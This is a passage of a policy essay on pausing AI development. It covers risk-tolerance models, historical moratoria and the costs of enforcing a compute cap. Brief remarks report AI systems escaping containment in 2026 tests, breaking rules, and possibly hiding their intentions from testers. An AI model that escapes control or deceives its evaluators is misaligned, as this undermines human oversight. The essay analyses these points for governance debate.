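If the annual risk is 2 percent, the best policy at every level of risk aversion in the table is not to use the AI at all, because the risk would cost 12 percent of annual consumption and the gain is only 10 percent. At the lowest level, doubling the risk therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of two.

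He then considers an AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction when people first use it. With a risk aversion of 2, they should accept up to a 4.9 percent chance of extinction in exchange for 10 percent growth. Even for infinite consumption, they should accept no more than 7.1 percent, because consumption can improve a life only so much. With a risk aversion of 3, the most they should accept for 10 percent growth is 1.9 percent, close to the 2 percent that Aaronson gave as his own limit.

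The highest extinction risk worth accepting rises if AI also helps people live longer. If AI halved the death rate, the limit for 10 percent growth would rise to 29 percent with a risk aversion of 2, and 26.5 percent with a risk aversion of 3. A longer life doesn't lose its appeal as extra consumption does, and people can weigh it directly against the chance of dying. Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction should therefore reject AI if it would only make people rich, but might accept it if it would double their lifespans.

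These limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk can be lowered, and that his calculations apply once the risk can't be lowered further. So even a high limit is not an argument against a pause that would make AI safer. Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses, and in a corrected version of his code from August 2025, a pause was optimal in some cases.

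Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would think the chance of extinction worse, since extinction would also prevent all future generations. No single level of risk aversion fits everybody, either. As Jones points out, poor people have more to gain from growth and may be more willing to take the risk than rich people.

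### Future people and people alive today

If future generations count as much as people alive today, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that each second's delay in settling our part of the universe loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

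He added that people who care mainly about those already alive should put more weight on speed, because many of them would die of old age during the wait. Bostrom (2026) works out that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

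The 97 percent figure again applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research, a delay is often worthwhile. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50 percent, it is 9.4 years. For people who value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best delays are longer, at 2.6 and 11.3 years. The delay is longest when research makes slow but real progress. If research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch at once or, if the risk is high enough, never to launch.

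In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that societies should not base decisions on the interests of existing people alone. Bostrom answered that voters and governments usually consider even fewer people's interests, since they care relatively little about foreigners. He also said the view could be one component of a more complex one. Studying one component separately is a reasonable way to approach a hard problem, but it means the 97 percent figure can't guide policy by itself.

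Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and when he allows for this, the delays he finds best become somewhat longer. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. Any single launch date would therefore sacrifice some people's interests to others', which should trouble a liberal whether the date is early or late.

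Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest when they can study the finished system before its release. He therefore recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. His argument supports a moratorium on deployment much better than an early halt to development. But the plan requires developers to contain a superintelligent system while they study it, and they failed to contain much weaker ones in the tests of 2026.

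His model of safety testing is more useful for drafting a law. In it, the best policy has no fixed launch date, and the launch moves earlier or later depending on test results. That favours making the end of a moratorium depend on findings, provided that officials would act on them. The tests he imagines can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

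### What a pause would teach

Amodei thinks the slowdown proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying them to learn about later dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two spent improving alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

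In terms of the earlier example, Amodei thinks that *q* was too low in 2023 and is high enough now. This is plausible, since researchers can now observe models breaking rules and test whether a remedy works. The view is also convenient for the head of a company that kept building in 2023, though that doesn't make it wrong. One could answer that governments might have used the time to train inspectors and write laws, which did not require better models to study.

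There is less evidence that a year or two would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a halt until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk, which it estimates could take decades of research. Both views could be right, because researchers might learn a good deal about present models in two years and still not know whether the same methods would control a superintelligence.

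Amodei wants companies to slow down rather than stop training models, and his argument about learning fits a slowdown somewhat better than a halt, because researchers would keep receiving new systems to study. But he also says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. If new models arrive faster than researchers can understand the old ones, a halt on training would let them catch up, and it would not reduce what they could learn until they had.

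Lawmakers would learn more from a moratorium if it left existing models available for study and if they said in advance what they wanted to find out. They might ask, for example, whether testers can reliably detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

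## What earlier moratoria did

In the argument over AI, supporters of a pause cite the geneticists who suspended some of their own experiments in 1974, while opponents cite halts that continued after the reasons for them had gone. Five cases from the past half-century give some idea of how often a halt ends on time, what people learn while it lasts and whom it harms. Few of them are strictly moratoria, since one began as a voluntary pause, another was a funding freeze and a third was really a ban.

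### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had an easy way to join DNA from almost any two organisms, so the worry extended beyond Berg's laboratory.

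Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment in a letter to the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One type would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. No law backed the request. The halt was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached, in the letter's words, "some resolution of the outstanding questions". That condition was vague, but Berg and colleagues also called for an international meeting early the next year, which in practice gave the halt an end date.

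Everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the danger, but that a few experiments should wait. This ended the general halt after seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the scientists' recommendations into guidelines for anyone who received its funding.

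The halt produced rules more than knowledge. Some of the best evidence about the risks came in 1979, when government scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus almost never infected mice. Officials relaxed the guidelines in steps. Wildavsky could fairly have claimed this as a success for trial and error, although the halt had given scientists time to design the containment used in the trials.

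The moratorium directly delayed work at a small number of laboratories, mainly those studying tumour viruses. The letter also alarmed politicians. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he would make the same choice again, and Berg replied that he didn't know.

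The guidelines lasted much longer than the moratorium. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing them, after they had been in place for nearly 50 years. The replacement was still a draft in late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers.

### Virus experiments, 2014 to 2017 and since 2025

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed part makes dangerous viruses deadlier or more contagious so that scientists can study what might arise naturally. Around 2011, two government-funded teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers responded with a voluntary pause of about a year. Federal laboratories then had a series of accidents in 2014. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reported that in one of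 them, as many as 75 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to anthrax.

In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). It could only ask privately funded laboratories to join the pause. The pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025).

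The freeze was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for an advisory board's work and a scientific conference, then three months to write the policy. The board took about 20 months and the officials another 18. NIH lifted the freeze on 19 December 2017, more than three years after it began.

In return for the pause on gain-of-function research, the government got a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and eight criteria for funding, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had supported the pause, called the result a small step forward. He objected to the criterion that a project must have no equally effective and safer alternative. He said a project would always meet it if researchers wanted to know whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between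 ferrets, because only the dangerous experiment could answer that question.

ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, lists only four projects that went through the new review process. Two of them had lost their funding in the freeze. Reviewers approved both with changes after finding that no safer method would answer the same question, and the funding arrived in 2019. The reviewers rejected the risky parts of the other two projects.

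The freeze covered some useful research. KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported that Kanta Subbarao, a government scientist, wanted to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test drugs on the animals during an outbreak. Another researcher received an order that covered even her monitoring of flu viruses already in circulation. But the definition was narrow enough to exclude work that later caused a major controversy. NIH concluded that neither the freeze nor the later review applied to a project on bat coronaviruses carried out partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

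President Trump suspended federal funding again on 5 May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) set the suspension to last at least until a new policy was ready and gave officials 120 days to write one. They took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, keeps the suspension in force for doubtful projects until agencies have issued guidance and set up a new review body. It also prohibits federal money for research that counts as "dangerous", subject to a review of the policy at least every four years. In late November Harvard Medical School still listed as paused the projects that NIH had flagged. The review body was due in October, but ASPR had said only that a federally funded research centre would run it and that details would follow.

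The new suspension is also far broader. The 2014 freeze covered three kinds of virus, whereas this one covers any infectious agent or toxin and seven kinds of result, including resistance to drugs. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards by July 2025, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. It argues that many of these studies examined resistance the bacterium already has. It also cites a Washington Post report that a senior NIH official added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the suspension after the agency's reviewers had judged them safe. The group is not neutral, since it wants the money restored, but tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and delaying a useful treatment by even a few months would lead to many more deaths.

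An American Society for Microbiology official told CIDRAP that the country should instead spend on safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Privately funded laboratories can still do the prohibited research, and the policy's drafters concede that stopping them would require a new law.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1998 to 2004

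American ships began bringing genetically modified soya to Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Officials had said for years that the beef was safe, so the public put little trust in their assurances about the soya.

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified products after October 1998, although no European law ever suspended approvals. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the Union had rules for labelling these products and tracing them through the food chain. Those rules took full effect in April 2004. The following month the European Commission approved a genetically modified sweetcorn for import, the first approval in five years and seven months.

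The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the European Union's delays in approving genetically modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the Union had maintained a general moratorium in practice between June 1999 and August 2003, which broke its duty to complete approval procedures without undue delay. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe, or on whether the Union could require approval before sale. The Union lost because it had failed to make decisions, and the panel might have accepted a refusal based on a proper risk assessment.

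Europe did pay for research on genetic modification, and in 2010 the European Commission summed up 25 years of it, from more than 130 projects. It concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. Neither this finding nor the end of the halt on approvals changed much on farms. European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a maize approved in 1998, and when a 2015 law let member states opt out of cultivation, more than half did so.

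American officials estimated the lost maize exports at about $300 million a year. Poorer countries may have suffered more. Zambia refused genetically modified maize from the United States during a food shortage in 2002, partly because its government feared losing exports to Europe, though it also cited health concerns.

### Supersonic flight over land, from 1973

The boom from an aircraft flying faster than sound is a textbook externality, because people hear it along the aircraft's whole path. In 1964 the American government flew fighter jets over Oklahoma City and produced more than 1,200 booms in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms.

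In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land without special permission. The rule set no condition for ending, so it was a ban rather than a moratorium. It had lasted more than 50 years when, in June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it within 180 days and replace it with a noise standard.

The rule limited speed, although the complaint was about noise. An engineer who designed a silent supersonic airliner couldn't have sold it for the route from New York to Los Angeles, so few people tried to design one. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test jet, with permission, faster than the speed of sound over the Mojave Desert, and no boom reached the ground. At the right speed and height, the warmer air below bends the sound back upwards.

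The losses from the ban are hard to measure. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, burned so much fuel that it might have failed on American routes even without the ban, and only 14 of them ever carried paying passengers. The larger loss may be the quieter aircraft that nobody developed, and Hayek thought no one could estimate losses of that kind.

### Editing human embryos, the calls of 2019 and 2025

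In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

In *Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019) asked governments to pledge not to let anyone start a pregnancy with an edited embryo for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, any country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and found broad agreement among its citizens. Laboratory research would continue throughout. Berg was among the 18 signatories.

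Governments never adopted the global pledge, but national laws had much the same effect. In a survey published in 2020, Baylis and others found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. Since late 2015, the US Congress has attached a clause to the annual budget that stops regulators from considering applications for trials using such embryos. The clause expires each year, and Congress has always renewed it. In May 2025, after the five years suggested for the pledge had passed, three professional and industry bodies for gene therapy called for a moratorium of ten more years.

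Because the halt covered only pregnancies, scientists could go on learning about the danger. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University tried to correct a mutation that causes blindness and found that the editing tool often made embryos lose part or all of a chromosome. The halt has probably done little harm so far, because most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. But investors are becoming interested. By late 2025 a Californian start-up had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, so the halt may be harder to maintain over the next decade.

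### Two estimates of what caution costs

In two well-known studies, economists have tried to count the victims of a halt. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines Japan after the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Within about 14 months, Japan shut down all its reactors, which had supplied roughly 30 percent of its electricity. Utilities replaced the lost power using imported fuel. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions and much less in others, depending on how much each had relied on nuclear power.

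The study used these differences to estimate how much less electricity people used when it cost more, and whether this led to more deaths in cold weather. It found about 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the national figure would be around 4,600. For comparison, the study cites about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 from radiation.

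Fuel prices and the exchange rate also pushed up bills in those years, and the regional comparison removes only part of their effect. The government was also urging people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that those campaigns raised deaths in hot weather, so higher prices were only one way the shutdown did harm. The figure of 1,280 leaves out anyone killed by smoke from the extra fossil fuel.

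A bigger problem is the comparison with the accident, which the shutdown came too late to prevent. The shutdown was meant to prevent the next accident, so the deaths from cold should be compared with the expected deaths from running the reactors, which the study does not estimate. The expected deaths may well have been lower, since nuclear power has killed few people for the electricity it produces. The government could also have prevented many of the deaths from cold by subsidising heating for the old and the poor.

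Golden Rice is genetically engineered to supply vitamin A, a lack of which blinds and kills children in poor countries. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) used the theory of option value to work backward from the delay in introducing it in India. They calculated that waiting about ten years was reasonable only if the fears of a permanent mistake amounted to at least $199 million a year. They also calculated that Indians had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of the delay.

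Their figures assume that farmers could have had the rice from the early 2000s. The first version contained little of the nutrient it was designed to supply. A much better version appeared in 2005, but breeders then struggled to make it yield as well as ordinary rice. Stone and Glover, in *Disembedding Grain* (2017), blame such difficulties for much of the delay. Defenders of the rice reply that the rules slowed the breeding too, because every field trial needed a permit. Both probably contributed, but nobody has shown convincingly how much of the delay each caused. The $199 million is also only a residual, covering whatever the model can't otherwise explain about the delay, so calling it the power of the opposition is an interpretation.

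The Philippines approved Golden Rice for farmers in 2021. In April 2024 an appeals court withdrew the approval until the developers could prove the rice safe, a requirement that matches the strong form of the precautionary principle.

Both studies make it hard to assume that a halt is harmless, though neither shows that waiting is always wrong. The Japanese study points to the risk of halting something people already depend on. A ban on running existing AI models could do similar harm if hospitals or power companies had come to rely on them. A ban on training new models would act more like the delay of Golden Rice, since most of the people harmed by that delay had never heard of the rice.

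### Why some halts ended and others lasted

| Halt | Legal form | Exit condition | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Voluntary | An attempt to assess the hazards, with a meeting planned | 7 months |
| Virus experiments, 2014 | Funding freeze | A new policy, expected within a year | 3 years 2 months |
| Virus experiments, 2025 | Funding freeze | A new policy, and later also guidance and a review body | More than 18 months so far |
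| Modified crops, 1998 | Governments blocking approvals | New labelling and tracing rules | 5 years 7 months |
| Supersonic flight, 1973 | Regulation | None | Over 50 years |
| Embryo editing | National laws, and a yearly budget clause in the US | Usually none | Continuing |

The shortest halt was narrow and had a meeting already planned, and the longest had no exit condition. But naming a condition did not keep the 2014 freeze on schedule or stop officials from adding new conditions in 2026. Who had to meet the condition seems to have mattered more. At Asilomar, the scientists who decided whether to resume wanted to get back to their laboratories, whereas the officials who wrote the virus policies lost nothing by being late. Scientists can be too eager to lift restrictions on their own work, which is why few people would now leave such a decision to them alone.

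The 1974 moratorium worked partly because the expert community was small. Most of the scientists who could do the experiments would have fit in one conference hall and would have heard about anyone who broke the moratorium. The small community also made the 2014 freeze easy to apply, because NIH could write to each project individually.

The effect of commercial stakes is harder to judge. A halt that costs powerful companies money is more difficult to impose, but those companies will keep trying to end it. There was no biotechnology industry to resist the halt when Berg's letter appeared, which made it easy to start. Genentech, the first large company in the field, was founded two years later. A lack of commercial interest can also make a halt last. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, so for decades no domestic manufacturer had much reason to fight the speed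 rule. Pressure for repeal grew when start-ups wanted to sell aircraft. Foreign exporters, who likewise had sales at stake, took Europe to the World Trade Organization.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The 1974 halt was narrow, was tied to a date, involved few people and threatened little profit, so nobody can tell which of these features mattered. Five famous cases are also a poor sample. Commercial whaling would have pointed the other way on exit conditions. Governments agreed in 1982 to stop it and to reassess the decision by 1990, but the moratorium is still in force. Nor can any of these cases show that a halt prevented a disaster. If recombinant bacteria had been as dangerous as Berg feared, the halt might have saved many lives and would still have looked as unnecessary afterwards as it does now.

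AI lacks nearly all the conditions that made the 1974 halt easy. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a freeze on public grants would barely affect it. The companies that train the most capable models are few enough that they might all meet in one room, but they are competitors with a great deal of money at stake. Geneticists could test the feared harms on mice, inside containment they understood, whereas AI researchers have no agreed test for whether a system would escape control. The speed rule and the current virus suspension give some support to predictions that an AI pause would become permanent, but the size of the industry is a reason to doubt those predictions.

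The supersonic rule is the more useful precedent for limits on AI. Officials chose to limit speed because it was easy to measure, and they kept the limit long after engineers knew that aircraft could exceed it without the noise. The computing power used to train a model is also easy to measure, but as methods improved, developers could build a dangerous model below a legal cap, while a harmless one above it would remain illegal. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by making the cap expire unless they voted to renew it, though the American clause on embryo editing shows that yearly renewal can easily become routine.

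## What it costs to enforce a halt

Officials can't enforce a cap on computing power unless they know who owns the chips and what the owners are running on them. The most detailed plan for finding out comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to prevent superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing while people went on using existing models. They call their numbers guesses and concede that no government is ready to sign. But few other supporters of a halt have described enforcement in enough detail to show whom it would affect.

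### Counting chips and inspecting training runs

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on a computer.

| Operations used to train a model | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | Train it without telling anyone |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Train it if inspectors approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Nothing, because the training is illegal |

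The upper limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model can do before training it. People could keep using existing models, but modifying one could take no more than 10²³ operations.

A developer training a model between the two limits would have to show inspectors all its code and training data, and use only techniques on an approved list. It would also need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. So a university in Ohio that had never endangered anyone might need a Chinese official's signature to train a fairly small model. The coalition's technical staff could exempt work they thought safe, such as medical software. In practice, this part of the moratorium is a licensing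 rule that gives officials the kind of discretion Hayek distrusted.

The halt would not work if people could hide chips. Within 120 days, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment at a declared site. Owners would keep their rights to the chips and could use them remotely, but they would need permission to move them and supervision even to throw away a broken one. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower training limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Very few individuals own that many, so the rule would mainly affect small companies and university laboratories with their own machines.

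The smallest sites would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate a data centre with 100,000 chips easily and one with 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000, and think a site with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Police would have to look for those through sales records, electricity use, interviews with technicians and searches. Finding the last few chips would intrude most on privacy, because officials would have to question many innocent owners to find one who was hiding chips.

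At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off. The data centre's customers would lose some privacy, or their service, because of what somebody else might be training. Connecting the chips with slow cables might be less intrusive. It could prevent training, which currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, and still let customers run models without anyone reading their files. Chips that could securely report their own use might make most on-site inspection unnecessary, but they are probably years away.

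### Making research a crime

Developers can also improve AI without extra chips by finding better methods. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into training a model across scattered sites and designing better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

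Each government would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching research the coalition prohibited. A lecturer could break the law by explaining a prohibited idea. This is the hardest part of the plan to reconcile with the harm principle, because the lecturer endangers people only if somebody else builds what she describes. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and defend it here only because they think a halt would fail without it.

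Supporters of moratoria point out that democracies have restricted technical information before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violated freedom of speech. The United States also treated encryption software as a munition until 1996. That precedent helps opponents of moratoria more, since the controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products and did little to stop foreigners from writing their own.

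American and Chinese officials could check for forbidden research by interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. How intrusive this would be depends on how many people they watch. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main conferences and tens of millions may know the basics. Watching those 5,000 would be comparable to vetting people who work with nuclear secrets. But the draft would also cover people who had left the field, so an engineer who quit to teach mathematics might have to keep reporting her job to the government.

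The draft leaves the punishments to each country, though Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. The coalition would start with sanctions against countries that broke the rules and could go on to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters. Even a well-aimed strike could kill technicians and people nearby, and it might start a war, so a liberal has to count those risks among the harms of enforcement.

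### Powers that outlast the danger

Liberals fear that governments would keep the powers used to enforce a halt and find other uses for them. Officials who can check what every data centre is running can also look for a dissident's website, and the power to shut down a dangerous training run could be used to take a newspaper offline. People also get used to surveillance, so they may not demand their privacy back when the danger has passed.

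Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse their system, but think the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is fifty years away, or impossible, would be accepting the surveillance for little benefit.

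A halt may also concentrate power if it is meant to be temporary. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. An international body that gave approvals would have to examine new systems, which he thinks would be difficult unless countries shared algorithms and other secrets. One institution could then end up controlling AI development. A permanent ban would not need such a body, so liberals who insist that a halt be temporary, as most would, may have to accept a more powerful authority to end it.

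Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favours restraint in principle. He thinks opponents who admit that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but refuse to prepare for it, are in effect planning to die. His support for restraint gives more weight to his doubts about how governments would carry it out.

Governments might also exempt themselves from a halt. Dean Ball's fear of a state monopoly on powerful AI applies to any halt that leaves military laboratories alone. The draft forbids governments as well as companies to build superintelligence, but it allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. Surprise inspections are a larger gap, because they need the consent of every member of the coalition's council. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Their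 spies would still watch each other, and the Soviet Union and the United States accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. But the two governments most able to run a secret project would have a power to refuse searches that companies lack.

Enforcement might also intrude on everyone and still fail to prevent evasion. Smuggled chips leave few records. Developers may learn to train a large model across many small, legal clusters. *The Closing Window* raises the possibility of asking internet providers to look for the traffic this would create, and it warns that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips beforehand. Decades of effort have not eliminated tax havens, and a country that secretly built superintelligence could hope to gain far more than a tax haven does. A partly effective halt may be the worst outcome for liberty, since honest people would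 bear the restrictions while the least scrupulous developers carried on.

### A pause that nobody lifts

In March 2011, after the accident at Fukushima, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on its plan to extend the lives of nuclear plants, and shut down the oldest reactors. That summer parliament voted to abandon nuclear power, and the last plants closed in 2023. Critics of an AI pause expect that it would also become permanent. A legislature could turn a temporary halt into a ban by voting for one or by repeatedly extending the halt. Officials could get the same result by setting a safety standard that no developer could meet.

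The last of these seems the most likely with AI, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions during tests. Delay may also make resuming harder. Chips and untested ideas would build up in the meantime, so the first new models might be far better than the last ones before the halt, and a cautious official could cite that jump as a reason to wait longer.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would have no end date. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving AI safety problems and agreed on how to control superintelligence. World leaders could add other requirements, such as a solution to unemployment, though liberals would reject unemployment as grounds for coercion. Every council member would have to agree to any amendment, so China and the United States could each keep the other's companies from resuming. The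 head of the technical staff, however, could immediately tighten many of the limits for up to 30 days.

Some supporters want a very long halt anyway. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan to work for a global pause "hopefully lasting decades", during which people might also "fortify" it so that it could last indefinitely. Legislators who vote for a short pause may therefore find that some of their allies oppose ending it.

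*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect that a pause would delay AI for a long time. AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting more money into it. If a pause broke that momentum, they might not come back, and progress would then depend on the slow, general improvement of computer chips. The essay concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate risk of extinction.

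In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart a halted technology for an extremely long time, because they would not forget something so valuable. She compares this worry to that of a person on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again.

Both could be right about different lengths of time. Investors might well stay away for ten years. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s and recovered each time, but those recoveries didn't have to wait for a change in the law. A thirty-year halt would not be permanent, but many people alive today would die before they saw any benefit from the technology.

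### When freedom itself becomes dangerous

The case against enforcement has so far assumed that a free society can survive its own inventions, which Nick Bostrom questioned in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

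Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Making one requires uranium or plutonium and a large industrial plant, so only governments have managed it. But physicists did not know in advance that it would be this difficult. If people could have made a bomb at home from common materials, some of them would have used it, and cities could not have survived. In such a world, he argues, civilisation would need extremely effective policing and some form of global government. He imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone has to wear around the neck. It sends sound and video to computers, which alert an officer if the wearer does something suspicious. Bostrom recognises how useful this would be to a tyrant, and he claims only that a sufficiently bad invention could make living without such surveillance worse.

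Michael Huemer, an American libertarian philosopher who has defended anarchism, has good reason to resist this conclusion, but he takes much the same argument seriously in his essay *The Case for Tyranny*. People can safely leave one another alone as long as one person can do only limited damage before the others stop him. That becomes less true as weapons become more powerful and easier to get. Suppose that anyone on Earth could kill everybody else, and that only one person in 100 million wanted to. Among eight billion people there would be 80 such people, and the police would have to stop every one.

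This argument combines the harm principle, which liberals accept, with a prediction about technology, so a liberal has to answer the prediction. One answer is that defences may improve as quickly as weapons, as they often have. Another is that a world government with total surveillance could become a permanent disaster. Sunstein's objection to strong precaution also applies, because a rule against every possible catastrophe would forbid both the dangerous technology and the tyranny that might prevent it.

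Supporters of a halt can also use Huemer's argument. If cheap and deadly technology would eventually force people to choose between tyranny and destruction, they should prefer to stop it while it is still expensive and a government has to watch only a few companies instead of everyone. But this reasoning holds only if the halt keeps the technology from becoming cheap.

### Whether watching a few large sites is enough

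Training a frontier model may now take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Inspecting them would resemble inspecting nuclear plants, which most liberals tolerate. It would intrude far less than a freedom tag, and nearly everyone could keep using computers as before.

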